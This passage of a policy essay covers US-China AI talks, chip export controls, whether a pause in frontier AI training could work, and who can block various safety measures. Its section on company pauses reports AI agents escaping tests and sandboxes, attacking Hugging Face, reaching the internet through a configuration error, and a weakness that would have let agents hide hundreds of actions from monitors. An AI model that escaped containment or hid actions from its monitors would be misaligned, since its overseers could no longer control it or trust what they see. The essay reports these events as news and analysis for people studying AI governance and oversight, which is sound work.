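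In September, during Xi's state visit, the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the White House's list of results. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other.

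American officials quickly said that they had conceded little. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods of testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that their interests would not always coincide.

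Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He added that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The American broadcaster VOA did not find the agreement in any of the written statements released after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

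An earlier promise was narrower but better documented. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their written summaries, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

| Agreement | Public record | Effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions (2024) | Written summaries from both governments | None |
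| Talks between the governments on AI (May 2026) | Chinese foreign ministry statement | None |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | White House fact sheet | None |
| Human involvement in major military actions (November 2026) | Bessent's account | None |

Trump went further in conversation after Shenzhen, saying that both he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He has not said which regulations he means, and VOA quotes him rejecting "any form of globalist regulation". The two men were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

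Beijing has been no more willing to slow down. According to Alberto, Xi turned down Amodei's plan in September, just as Trump did. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi had said much the same in Washington. Both countries could claim to be pursuing this goal while they race.

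AI is also only one part of a relationship that both leaders want to keep calm. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), an account of the leaders' tea at the White House, Xi talks about trade and mutual respect but not AI. One meeting is weak evidence of Chinese policy. Still, a dispute over trade or Taiwan could easily end the AI talks as well.

### Exchanging warnings and limiting development

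A country gives up much less by warning the other than by accepting a limit. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that it was an accident, and perhaps explain how to stop the agents. Both countries would benefit, whichever was ahead in AI, and American companies could keep training larger models.

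Governments might still hesitate to send such a warning, because it would reveal that a company had lost control of a system, and perhaps how capable that system was. A government that feared embarrassment could wait until the other side noticed the damage. The two countries therefore need to agree in advance on what counts as an incident, including whether an escape counts if it has not yet harmed anyone abroad.

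The exchange of testing methods is more useful as preparation for limits. If both governments tested models for hacking ability in the same way, they could describe a danger in the same terms and perhaps agree on a level that no model should exceed. But knowing how the other side tests its models would not allow either government to test them itself. A limit on training would also require an agreed ceiling, a count of each side's chips, inspectors with a right of entry, and an agreed response to violations. The results the White House listed in September include none of these.

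The military restriction the two leaders have accepted may be harder to check than a limit on training. An inspector who visits a command centre can see that an officer has to approve an attack, but a programmer could remove that step within minutes of the inspector's leaving. A large training run is much harder to hide because it uses thousands of chips. The leaders probably chose the military promise because each gives up little by making it. Neither wants software to start a war by mistake, so each government would benefit from keeping the promise even if the other broke it. If the leaders came to see an uncontrollable AI as an equal danger to themselves, they would start to see limits on training in a similar way.

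Kratsios' objection to global governance clearly rules out Buterin's proposal, which requires weekly signatures from three international bodies. It less clearly rules out an agreement between two governments to inspect each other's data centres, because that would not require an international body. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar inspections for nuclear missiles.

### Chip controls and the Nvidia affair

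American export controls slow Chinese companies and so help the United States keep its lead, which could give Americans time to be cautious. If American companies were twelve months ahead and both countries progressed at the same speed, the Americans could halve their speed for two years, or stop for one, before the Chinese caught up. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably "many years" behind. Chinese AI models are much closer, because a model's quality also depends on a company's methods and how many chips it can gather.

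However, Bessent and Trump talk about preserving the lead, not giving some of it up. A large lead may even make an agreement harder to keep. If the United States' expected payoff when both countries race were 2 instead of 1, the threat of a return to racing would deter it less from cheating, and China would need at least a 50 per cent chance of catching it instead of 33 per cent.

The controls also reduce trust. Chinese commentators expect Washington to keep tightening them, and agree that this will push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient, according to Asia Times (2026). Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which Kratsios, an American official, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Theft would shorten the American lead, and suspicion of theft makes each government less willing to let the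 other's inspectors near its data centres.

Self-sufficiency could also make a later agreement harder to verify. As long as China depends on foreign chips, the companies that make them can build in location checks or other safeguards. Once Chinese factories supply most of China's chips, those safeguards will require Beijing's cooperation. By November Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy with a licence, and Bessent said this was because they were building up their own supply.

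American policy has changed direction quickly. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues reported that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had been shipped. Nvidia later stopped the H200 sales.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, has faced allegations that it helped restricted chips reach China.

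Three bills to tighten export controls are close to becoming law. On 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to include them in the annual defence package, according to people who spoke to Eastland. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200, and restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips in data centres abroad. The Match Act would limit sales of the machines that make advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would require location checks.

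Congress had not passed the package by then, but it has passed one every year for half a century. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to remove a similar measure from that year's package. The three bills had been in preparation for months before the scandal, so the scandal probably made them easier to pass but wasn't the reason they were written.

The length of the ban on Blackwell-class chips will affect any later bargain with China. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe a version that would make it permanent. A president could offer to relax export controls in return for Chinese limits and inspections. If the law made the ban permanent, he would have to ask Congress first, and Beijing would have less reason to believe the offer. If the ban expired after 18 months, the question would return in 2028, when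 the two sides might have more experience of working together.

### What other governments can do

Other governments can set conditions for AI companies that want to sell in their markets, though they can't choose limits for the United States or China. The strongest example is the European Union, whose AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in Europe wherever the developer is based. The European Commission can now fine developers under the Act, and European regulators have shown they will use such powers by imposing privacy fines of as much as $1.3 billion.

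This power is weakest where the danger may appear first. A company that keeps a new model for its own research, as Anthropic has done with several, has no European customers to lose. A company can also release a model only outside Europe, in which case Europeans would lose access to it but frontier development would continue.

The Netherlands and Japan may have more influence through their factories than through their customers. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that print the circuits on advanced chips, and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron makes other essential equipment. The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies before imposing controls on foreign companies. ASML expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, so the Dutch government has something to lose by agreeing. An earlier version of the bill would have banned companies from servicing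 restricted machines in China, but lawmakers have since changed it to allow servicing with American permission.

Many of these governments became less interested in safety during 2025. Kraus (2025) pointed out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the G7's AI statement that summer did not contain the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and kept postponing a law on AI. The European Commission withdrew a proposal on liability for harm from AI, and the Swedish prime minister called for a pause in introducing the AI Act. Some cooperation continued, including the first talks on AI between Britain and China.

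American pressure was one cause. The Trump administration lobbied against the AI Act's implementation and threatened tariffs over foreign rules that hurt American technology companies. But France had turned against regulating general-purpose models in late 2023, more than a year before Trump returned to office. Only 18 months before that reversal, it had proposed extending the act to such models. Kraus connects the reversal to the rise of Mistral, a French AI company whose co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that the act could kill the company.

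## Whether a pause is bound to fail

Whether a pause in AI training is possible depends on who would pause. One company can stop training without anyone else's consent, and one country can stop if its own government decides to. Only a worldwide pause needs rival powers to agree. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted a limit on training, and many people conclude from this that a pause is impossible. A pause can fail because somebody blocks it or because it does no good.

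*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) similarly separates individual restraint, which one developer can practise alone, from collective restraint, in which several slow down together. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, starts from the premise that making AI safe takes time. Some people admit that AI might kill everyone unless developers slow down, yet rule out slowing down. In his view, they have no plan for surviving if a slowdown proves necessary.

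### One company

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the stoppages of the summer, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the one in September:

| Company | What stopped | How long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
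| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and the riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Claude models had escaped from cybersecurity tests |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet |

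During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened its network before it resumed training. It announced this on 23 October, a day after METR and Redwood Research published further weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the reported weaknesses that affect its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

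So a frontier company can stop some of its most valuable work at short notice, learn something useful and start again. The pauses are much weaker evidence that a company could hold back for long. Eleven days is too short for a rival to gain much. OpenAI also decided itself when its systems were safe enough to restart, and it stopped to repair its own security, which it might have done even without competitors. A company that stopped because its next model might be too capable would have no list of repairs to finish, and its investors would keep asking when training would resume.

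Carlsmith describes two kinds of longer solo pause. A company can "burn a lead" by stopping while it is ahead to work on safety, but only for as long as its lead lasts. Or it can drop out of the race, accept that it will fall behind, and perhaps do safety research that everyone can use. The companies still racing would remain as dangerous as before, and the new leader might be less careful than the old one.

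David Sacks, co-chairman of the US president's council of science and technology advisers, thinks companies that see a danger should simply slow down. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *奧特曼、馬斯克、阿莫迪齊喊放慢AI 硬體缺貨潮要涼了嗎？* that he said they don't need to pretend they need permission. He is right that no government would stop them, but his remark doesn't cover the rivals who carry on. Amodei says the United States can slow down only as far as its lead over China allows.

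Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks critics of unilateral pauses have attacked too crude a version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) responds to a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. In Irving's version, a leading company stops training frontier models and defines the pause to suit its own teams. It moves staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them, and it resumes training if the other companies don't follow. A company six months ahead that paused for three months would still be ahead at the end.

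Irving doesn't think it would be easier to get each company to promise that it will pause once the others do, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, and companies seldom act on such evidence. His own plan has the same difficulty later, when the company has to judge whether its rivals have done enough for it to stay stopped.

### One country

In June, the US government forced Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). This was apparently the suspension that Fortune attributed to export controls. It affected the use of finished models, and a ban on training would need a different legal basis. But that ban would apply to the same few companies that complied in June.

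Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about national rules, but less so than about international ones. Governments already demand detailed safety evidence for passenger aircraft and nuclear power stations, and they ban some research, such as work on chemical weapons. He thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to produce at least as much evidence, and that a neutral third party should certify that evidence before the company goes ahead. Some people would train models illegally, but a government that seriously enforced a ban could deter most of them.

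Opponents of a pause expect AI development to move elsewhere. Researchers who care least about safety would join companies in countries without a pause, perhaps without moving there. Illegal laboratories would rent chips abroad. Law-abiding companies would exploit gaps in the definition of a frontier model, for example by building models just below the limit and using them more efficiently. Other governments would see a chance to catch up and spend more on AI.

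These are reasonable predictions, but how much they matter depends on which country pauses. If Britain paused alone, its researchers could continue their work in California the following month. If the United States paused, researchers who left would need enormous numbers of chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. The US government could also tighten its controls on exports and remote access at the same time as the pause.

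Foreign progress would still limit how long the pause could usefully last. The online essay *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) supports a slowdown but argues that one by a single country doesn't work. It therefore sets out ways for the two countries to check on each other, with a scenario that begins after a "warning shot", an accident alarming enough to change minds. The essay is right that a single country can't make a halt of many years work. But a leading country can still gain from a pause shorter than its lead, provided it uses the time.

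### All countries at once

A worldwide pause would not need every government to volunteer. Carlsmith describes a range of arrangements, from a treaty that every country joins freely to a pause that one powerful coalition imposes on the rest. Most realistic versions would combine rewards, such as access to AI services, with penalties, such as the loss of chip supplies. The more a coalition relies on force, the greater the risk of war. Under another proposal, rival countries would hold each other back by sabotaging frontier projects. Carlsmith thinks this could easily break down, because a country might learn to defend itself.

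Sceptics answer that each country would gain money and military power by refusing to join, or by joining and cheating. Governments would also have to agree that the danger is great enough to justify giving these up, and they might have only a few years to reach that agreement. Carlsmith replies that people judge a pause's chances by today's politics, which may change a great deal once AI starts to transform ordinary life. He borrows the example of the Allies in the Second World War, who mobilised 60 to 80 million people. The example shows how much countries can do, but most of the Allies made that effort only after an attack on them or their neighbours.

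The physical side of a pause looks more promising. In Mint, the economist Barry Eichengreen and two colleagues point out that only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing chips. Each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come only from the German firm Zeiss. To train a model well beyond OpenAI's Astra, anyone breaking the pause would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were doing something else, such as running existing models for customers.

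Better methods are the weak point, because they reduce the number of chips a cheat needs. Suppose researchers halve the computing power required for a given level of ability every *h* months. A hidden project with a fraction *c* of the leader's computing power will then match the paused leader after

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*c*).

Carlsmith takes *h* to be about eight months, from a 2024 estimate with a range of 5 to 14 months. A project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Across the full range for *h*, the wait for the first project is between 17 months and nearly four years. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because fewer people would work on the methods and they would have fewer chips for experiments. If AI systems did the research, progress might speed up instead.

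Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he doubts that it could do so for decades. His figures also raise a problem for the ten-year pause that Eichengreen and colleagues support. If the computing power needed for a training run halves every eight months, it halves fifteen times in ten years, falling by a factor of about 33,000. A run that takes 300,000 chips today would then take nine. If each halving took three years, the run would still need about 30,000 chips, which inspectors would have a fair chance of finding. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that the length of the pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient.

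### Stopping the chip factories

If governments stopped AI training but let chips improve, companies would have far more computing power when the pause ended. Between 2006 and 2021, the performance of graphics chips for a given price doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, chips at the end of a ten-year pause would deliver sixteen times the performance for the same price. Companies might then make a sudden leap in capability, leaving people little time to notice and correct faults. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang.

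Some advocates of a pause conclude that only halting the production of training chips would work. The plan in Nautilus, from more than two dozen researchers, comes close to this. Factories would switch to chips that restrict the operations training requires, and owners would gradually retire the older ones. Eichengreen and colleagues would allow some training-capable chips to remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves".

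Halting chip production may not be the only workable approach. Governments could let the factories keep running and lower the legal limit on training every year, but inspectors would then have to monitor more chips each year. A production halt would at least stop that number from growing, though it would do less about improvements in training methods.

The longer a production halt is delayed, the more chips owners would have to retire and the more money investors could lose. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, waiting two years would make the stock of training chips more than five times as large, which would also give anyone trying to cheat more chips to divert.

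Some people who accept that a pause may be necessary would still rather wait. They think governments will attempt a pause only once, and that an unnecessary one would turn the public against AI safety. Others reply that nobody can time a pause precisely and that a first pause would make a second one easier. The growing stock of chips is a reason to pause chip factories early. This matters less if the pause covers only training, since a company can stop a training run in a day.

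### Would a pause ever end?

Other critics fear that a pause would last too long. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investment drives AI progress in the short run and depends on momentum. Without that momentum, investment would dry up, and a pause would probably turn into an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* reaches a similar conclusion from the history of regulation, citing bans on human cloning and on editing inheritable genes, which may never end unless they become impossible to enforce.

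Fears that a pause would become permanent are hard to reconcile with the objection that it would quickly collapse. If resuming training offered enough money and power to break a pause, investors would surely return once training became legal again. A pause might do either, depending on its design and length, but the same pause could not do both.

The argument about investment is also weaker if existing models keep running. 聯合新聞網 points out that today's AI agents can already do many tasks, so businesses would keep adopting them even if the models stopped improving, and it expects demand for hardware to shift toward running models. AI companies would still have customers and could keep many of their engineers, but investors would lose money and some of the skills needed to train models would disappear. Restarting would be much easier after two years than after ten.

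Waiting has a downside, which Carlsmith takes seriously. He discusses a 2026 analysis in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives, those who die during a pause lose the chance to live much longer. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. On the extreme assumption that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, another year of waiting helps people now alive only if it reduces the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

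The required reduction is smaller for someone who cares mainly about future generations. Carlsmith puts the risk of some other catastrophe ending civilisation at about 0.1 per cent a year, so for that person a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that the median AI researcher in a large 2024 survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent. Suppose it is 10 per cent, and the first year of a pause cuts it to 8. That year is worthwhile by either standard. If a later year cuts it from 3 per cent to 2.6, that year is worthwhile for future generations but not for people now alive, so two people who agree on the facts could still disagree about when to end the pause.

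Carlsmith expects the first few years of a pause to bring the largest gains, because researchers would solve the easier problems first. He criticises advocates who would keep a pause until somebody proves mathematically that AI is safe or nearly everyone agrees that it is. He would rather set a safety standard for each new level of AI and let developers proceed when they meet it. A pause with this rule is less likely to last forever by accident.

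Opponents also say that safety research would stagnate, because researchers could test their ideas only on old models. Before 2020, researchers had no general-purpose models as capable as GPT-3, and much of the theory they produced has proved of little use. This is a good reason not to ban experiments during a pause. Carlsmith would allow research on existing models, including safety research by AI systems. During OpenAI's eleven-day halt to frontier training, the AI agents it deployed found serious faults in its systems, which suggests that such research could be productive.

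### Who would enforce it

An organisation strong enough to stop the United States and China from training AI might also be able to rule them. Some opponents of a pause consider permanent tyranny so likely and so terrible that they would reject even a pause that worked. Carlsmith supports building the ability to pause, but his most prominent worry about it is dangerous concentrations of power.

He is less worried about national regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and competing manufacturers can show it their designs without showing them to each other. No one is as clearly neutral between rival countries. If an American company had to explain its methods to an international body to get permission to train a larger model, the US government would assume that some of the officials were working for China and would pass the methods on.

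Carlsmith sees no easy solution. The countries could share all their methods, but the leader would lose much of its advantage. They could merge their work into one project, but whoever controlled it would control the most powerful AI in the world. Or they could approve nothing, but then the pause would never end. He also criticises safety advocates who ignore the possibility that democracies would lose their lead to authoritarian governments.

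The power needed to enforce a pause depends on what inspectors must find. Counting chips in large data centres would intrude mainly on a few companies. Making sure that nobody anywhere was improving training methods would require watching researchers' computers and conversations, which Carlsmith finds much more frightening. A pause that lasted a few years and controlled only chips would avoid most of that surveillance, though some secret research would continue.

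Carlsmith also suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing what they do and giving their powers an expiry date. Buterin's weekly signatures from three organisations follow the same principle. These measures don't remove the danger of tyranny, but unrestrained development carries that danger too, since a company or government that won the race might become too powerful for anyone to remove.

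### Nuclear weapons, gene editing and germ warfare

Critics of a pause sometimes cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence that countries break such agreements. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than people expected. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy feared that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 there were seven, counting India, which had tested a device the year before, and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has any. Today there are nine, not counting South Africa, which built six bombs and then dismantled them.

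Kennedy was warning people rather than making a neutral forecast, and several countries held back partly because the United States had promised to defend them. The low number therefore doesn't prove that the treaty worked, but it does show that a powerful weapon need not spread to every country able to build it.

But the treaty mainly restrained countries that had no nuclear weapons. The countries that already had them kept building, and the world's total rose from under 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. A pause in frontier AI would have to restrain the leaders, so a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent. They agreed to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers for five years, and each used satellites to count the other's. Both largely kept to the freeze, but they fitted more warheads to each missile. Limits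 on chips could fail in the same way if companies learn to do more with each chip.

Scientists have shown more restraint in editing the genes of human embryos, and no worldwide treaty was needed. Many laboratories have the equipment, but very few people have tried to produce a child this way. When the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done so, other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. However, there was little money to make from such children, and no country fell behind its rivals by refusing to create them.

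The worst precedent for a pause is the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992. The convention had no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes germ weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines.

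Frontier training is easier to find than a germ laboratory, because it needs a huge number of chips and as much electricity as a city. A pause also wouldn't require any government to give up superintelligence, because nobody has it yet. In other respects, AI is harder to restrain than any of these technologies. Each better model brings in money, unlike a nuclear weapon. Most small improvements will be harmless, and nobody knows which one will be dangerous, so developers can always argue for one more. A new training method is also much easier to copy and hide than enriched uranium.

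### Whether predicting failure helps to cause it

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make it fail, because depositors who believe the rumour take out their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The claim that a pause is impossible may work in a similar way, because people who believe it have no reason to prepare for one.

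The AI researcher Katja Grace complained about this attitude in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. According to Matuschak, she thought the AI community had come to treat slowing down as unthinkable without examining it properly, and that people were extraordinarily ambitious about building AI but had little ambition to restrain it.

Carlsmith applies the point to countries. In his example, racing against a rival that holds back raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 per cent, so a government that believed those figures could easily prefer to hold back too. But if each government keeps saying the other will never agree to hold back, both may end up racing even though neither wanted to.

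Another sociologist, Mark Granovetter, showed in 1978 that a small change in expectations can have a large effect. Suppose ten companies are considering a pause. The first will support it alone, the second will if one other company does, the third if two others do, and so on up to the tenth, which needs nine. All ten end up supporting it. Now suppose the second company reads that pauses always fail and decides to wait for two supporters. Then only the first company supports the pause, although nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

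Something like the more hopeful version happened in September. Amodei published his essay on a Saturday morning, and Parekh recounts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI had publicly agreed with him by that night. Each probably found it easier to speak once a rival had. But agreeing with an essay committed them to very little, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had objected two days before it appeared.

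Expectations influence only people who might join a pause if others did. Carlsmith accepts that a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will race whatever anyone else does, and Trump's statements in September suggest that he may be such a leader. More optimism among campaigners wouldn't change his mind or stop researchers from finding methods that need fewer chips.

Exaggerating support for a pause would also be a mistake. Campaigners who believed they had the votes might reject a useful compromise or force a vote and lose it, and either could make the next attempt harder. It is fair to tell them that Congress is unlikely to impose a pause before January 2029. Because that forecast leaves a pause possible, companies, officials and researchers still have a reason to work out how one would operate, which they would be unlikely to do if they believed it could never happen.

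## Which parts of a distributed system governments can block

Governments' ability to block distributed safety infrastructure depends on the part, because each part needs the consent of different people. A company can invite outside evaluators without asking any government, but making the world's AI chips depend on weekly international signatures would require the agreement of the United States and China.

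| Part | Who must agree | Who can veto | Can one state or company start alone? | What is lost if others stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The company and the evaluator | The company; a government could also classify the work | Yes, as Anthropic did | Outsiders learn little about companies that refuse |
| Compulsory audits | A legislature and a governor or president | The governor or president; for state laws, also Congress and the courts | Yes, as Illinois did | Companies outside the law's reach go unaudited |
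| Safeguards for AI agents | The operator of a marketplace and the agents' owners | The operator; owners can also go elsewhere | Yes, on one platform | Careless owners use cheaper markets |
| Defensive technology | Whoever pays for it and installs it | Usually nobody; regulators must approve some products, such as vaccines | Yes | Unprotected people and computers stay exposed |
| Register of training runs | Developers, or a legislature if reporting is compulsory | Each developer, or a governor or president | Yes, for its own runs or for the developers it regulates | Runs elsewhere stay hidden |
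| Chip location checks | The chipmaker and its customers, or Congress and the president | The chipmaker while checks are voluntary; the president if they need a law | Yes, as Nvidia plans to | Smuggled chips and other makers' chips stay untracked |
| Signature-controlled chips | Chipmakers, three international bodies, and the governments of the main chip-producing countries | The United States or China | No, though one company could build the hardware | Chips without the control keep running |

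Six of the seven parts could start with one company or one state, so governments can't block the whole system. But some parts achieve much more than others when only one organization adopts them. A hospital that repairs its software is safer even if no other hospital does the same, whereas screening DNA orders achieves much less if an attacker can order from a company that doesn't screen. The claim that governments can prevent a distributed system is strongest for parts like DNA screening, where an attacker needs only one gap.

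### Starting without Washington

Anthropic needed only METR's agreement to bring evaluators inside the company. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic could end the arrangement just as easily, and the team is small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have rotating teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable. His objection is a good reason to treat METR's findings as partial and to add evaluators, but not to do without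 them.

A company can also keep a veto over particular findings. thezvi noted that Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, but the public still wouldn't know what the information was.

A state could take this veto away from companies. On 18 November 2026, California released a report, commissioned by Governor Newsom, that calls for independent monitors inside AI companies. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, it also recommends letting the state order emergency shutdowns and "cap" recursive self-improvement. They suggest that a similar law could limit the share of computing power that a company uses for research and development. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has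 promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations, starting in January. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, so a Californian law would be hard for them to avoid.

Congress could override such a law, but supporters of a moratorium on state AI rules could not get even 50 senators to back one in 2025, and Transformer's *A deal not worth making* predicted that future attempts would probably need 60. The Senate rule that helps opponents block a federal AI law therefore protects state laws too. President Trump can still challenge state AI laws in court, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to do so. Judges might accept compulsory audits more readily than a Californian order to shut down a data centre in Texas.

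### Chips that need governments' consent

Nvidia could build Buterin's trusted chip into its products without anyone's permission. But if a competitor sold hardware without the control, customers would have little reason to buy hardware that three outside bodies could switch off. Governments would therefore have to require the control, and one would not be enough. If the United States required it only on exported chips, American companies could keep training during a pause, which would defeat Buterin's aim of stopping everyone or no one. China would have to impose the same rule on its own factories. Both governments would also have to let the three bodies decide when to switch chips off, and the Trump administration has objected to any global governance of AI.

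A president may sign a bill he is reluctant to support, as could happen with the bill on chip location checks. By early November the administration had neither endorsed nor rejected the three chip bills in the annual defence package. The White House had added provisions to one of them on Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution predicted that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the package because he wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran.

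Supporters of weekly signatures could hardly use the same tactic. Both parties like location checks because they make it harder for China to obtain American chips, but the signatures would also restrict American companies and armed forces. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that the Commerce Department can already set the terms of advanced chip exports. A willing president could therefore require location checks without Congress, but no American official has comparable authority over chips in China.

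### If officials take control after a crisis

Permission can also be temporary. In *Locked Down*, an essay written after the July attack on Hugging Face, Leicht predicts that the US government will take control of frontier AI as it did with missiles and surveillance technology. He expects this to happen without anyone plotting it, as officials respond to each new danger with another restriction that looks sensible.

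According to Leicht, the government has already begun to restrict AI models without passing a law. It stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to a restricted model and told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models. He says the companies complied because they feared harsher measures and were also worried about the models' abilities. An executive order then asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying, to define which models concern national security. The order also lets the government examine new models for four weeks before their release. Leicht expects officials to learn that they can delay a release by taking longer over the tests.

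He compares the process to a ratchet. A restriction starts too broad, protests narrow it, and some of it stays. He also thinks control could last, because a government with the most advanced AI could use it to monitor chips and rival developers. Rulers had no comparable way to use printing presses to stop others from printing.

Events since then give his prediction some support. An intelligence chief now has more influence over AI policy, though he doesn't run the AI companies. In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role. But its members include the head of the consumer protection agency as well as a senior Pentagon official, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. The force will coordinate federal policy and will not be an AI research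 laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

Leicht proposes spreading some of the government's new power before the next shock. He wants civilian agencies such as CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stay involved and Congress to pass a modest law soon. He argues that waiting for a crisis is risky because laws written in a hurry tend to strengthen the president, as the Patriot Act did after the September 2001 attacks. He also wants outside evaluators to become so good at testing models that officials can't claim only an intelligence agency is competent to do it. He thinks many officials would be glad to leave the job to someone else.

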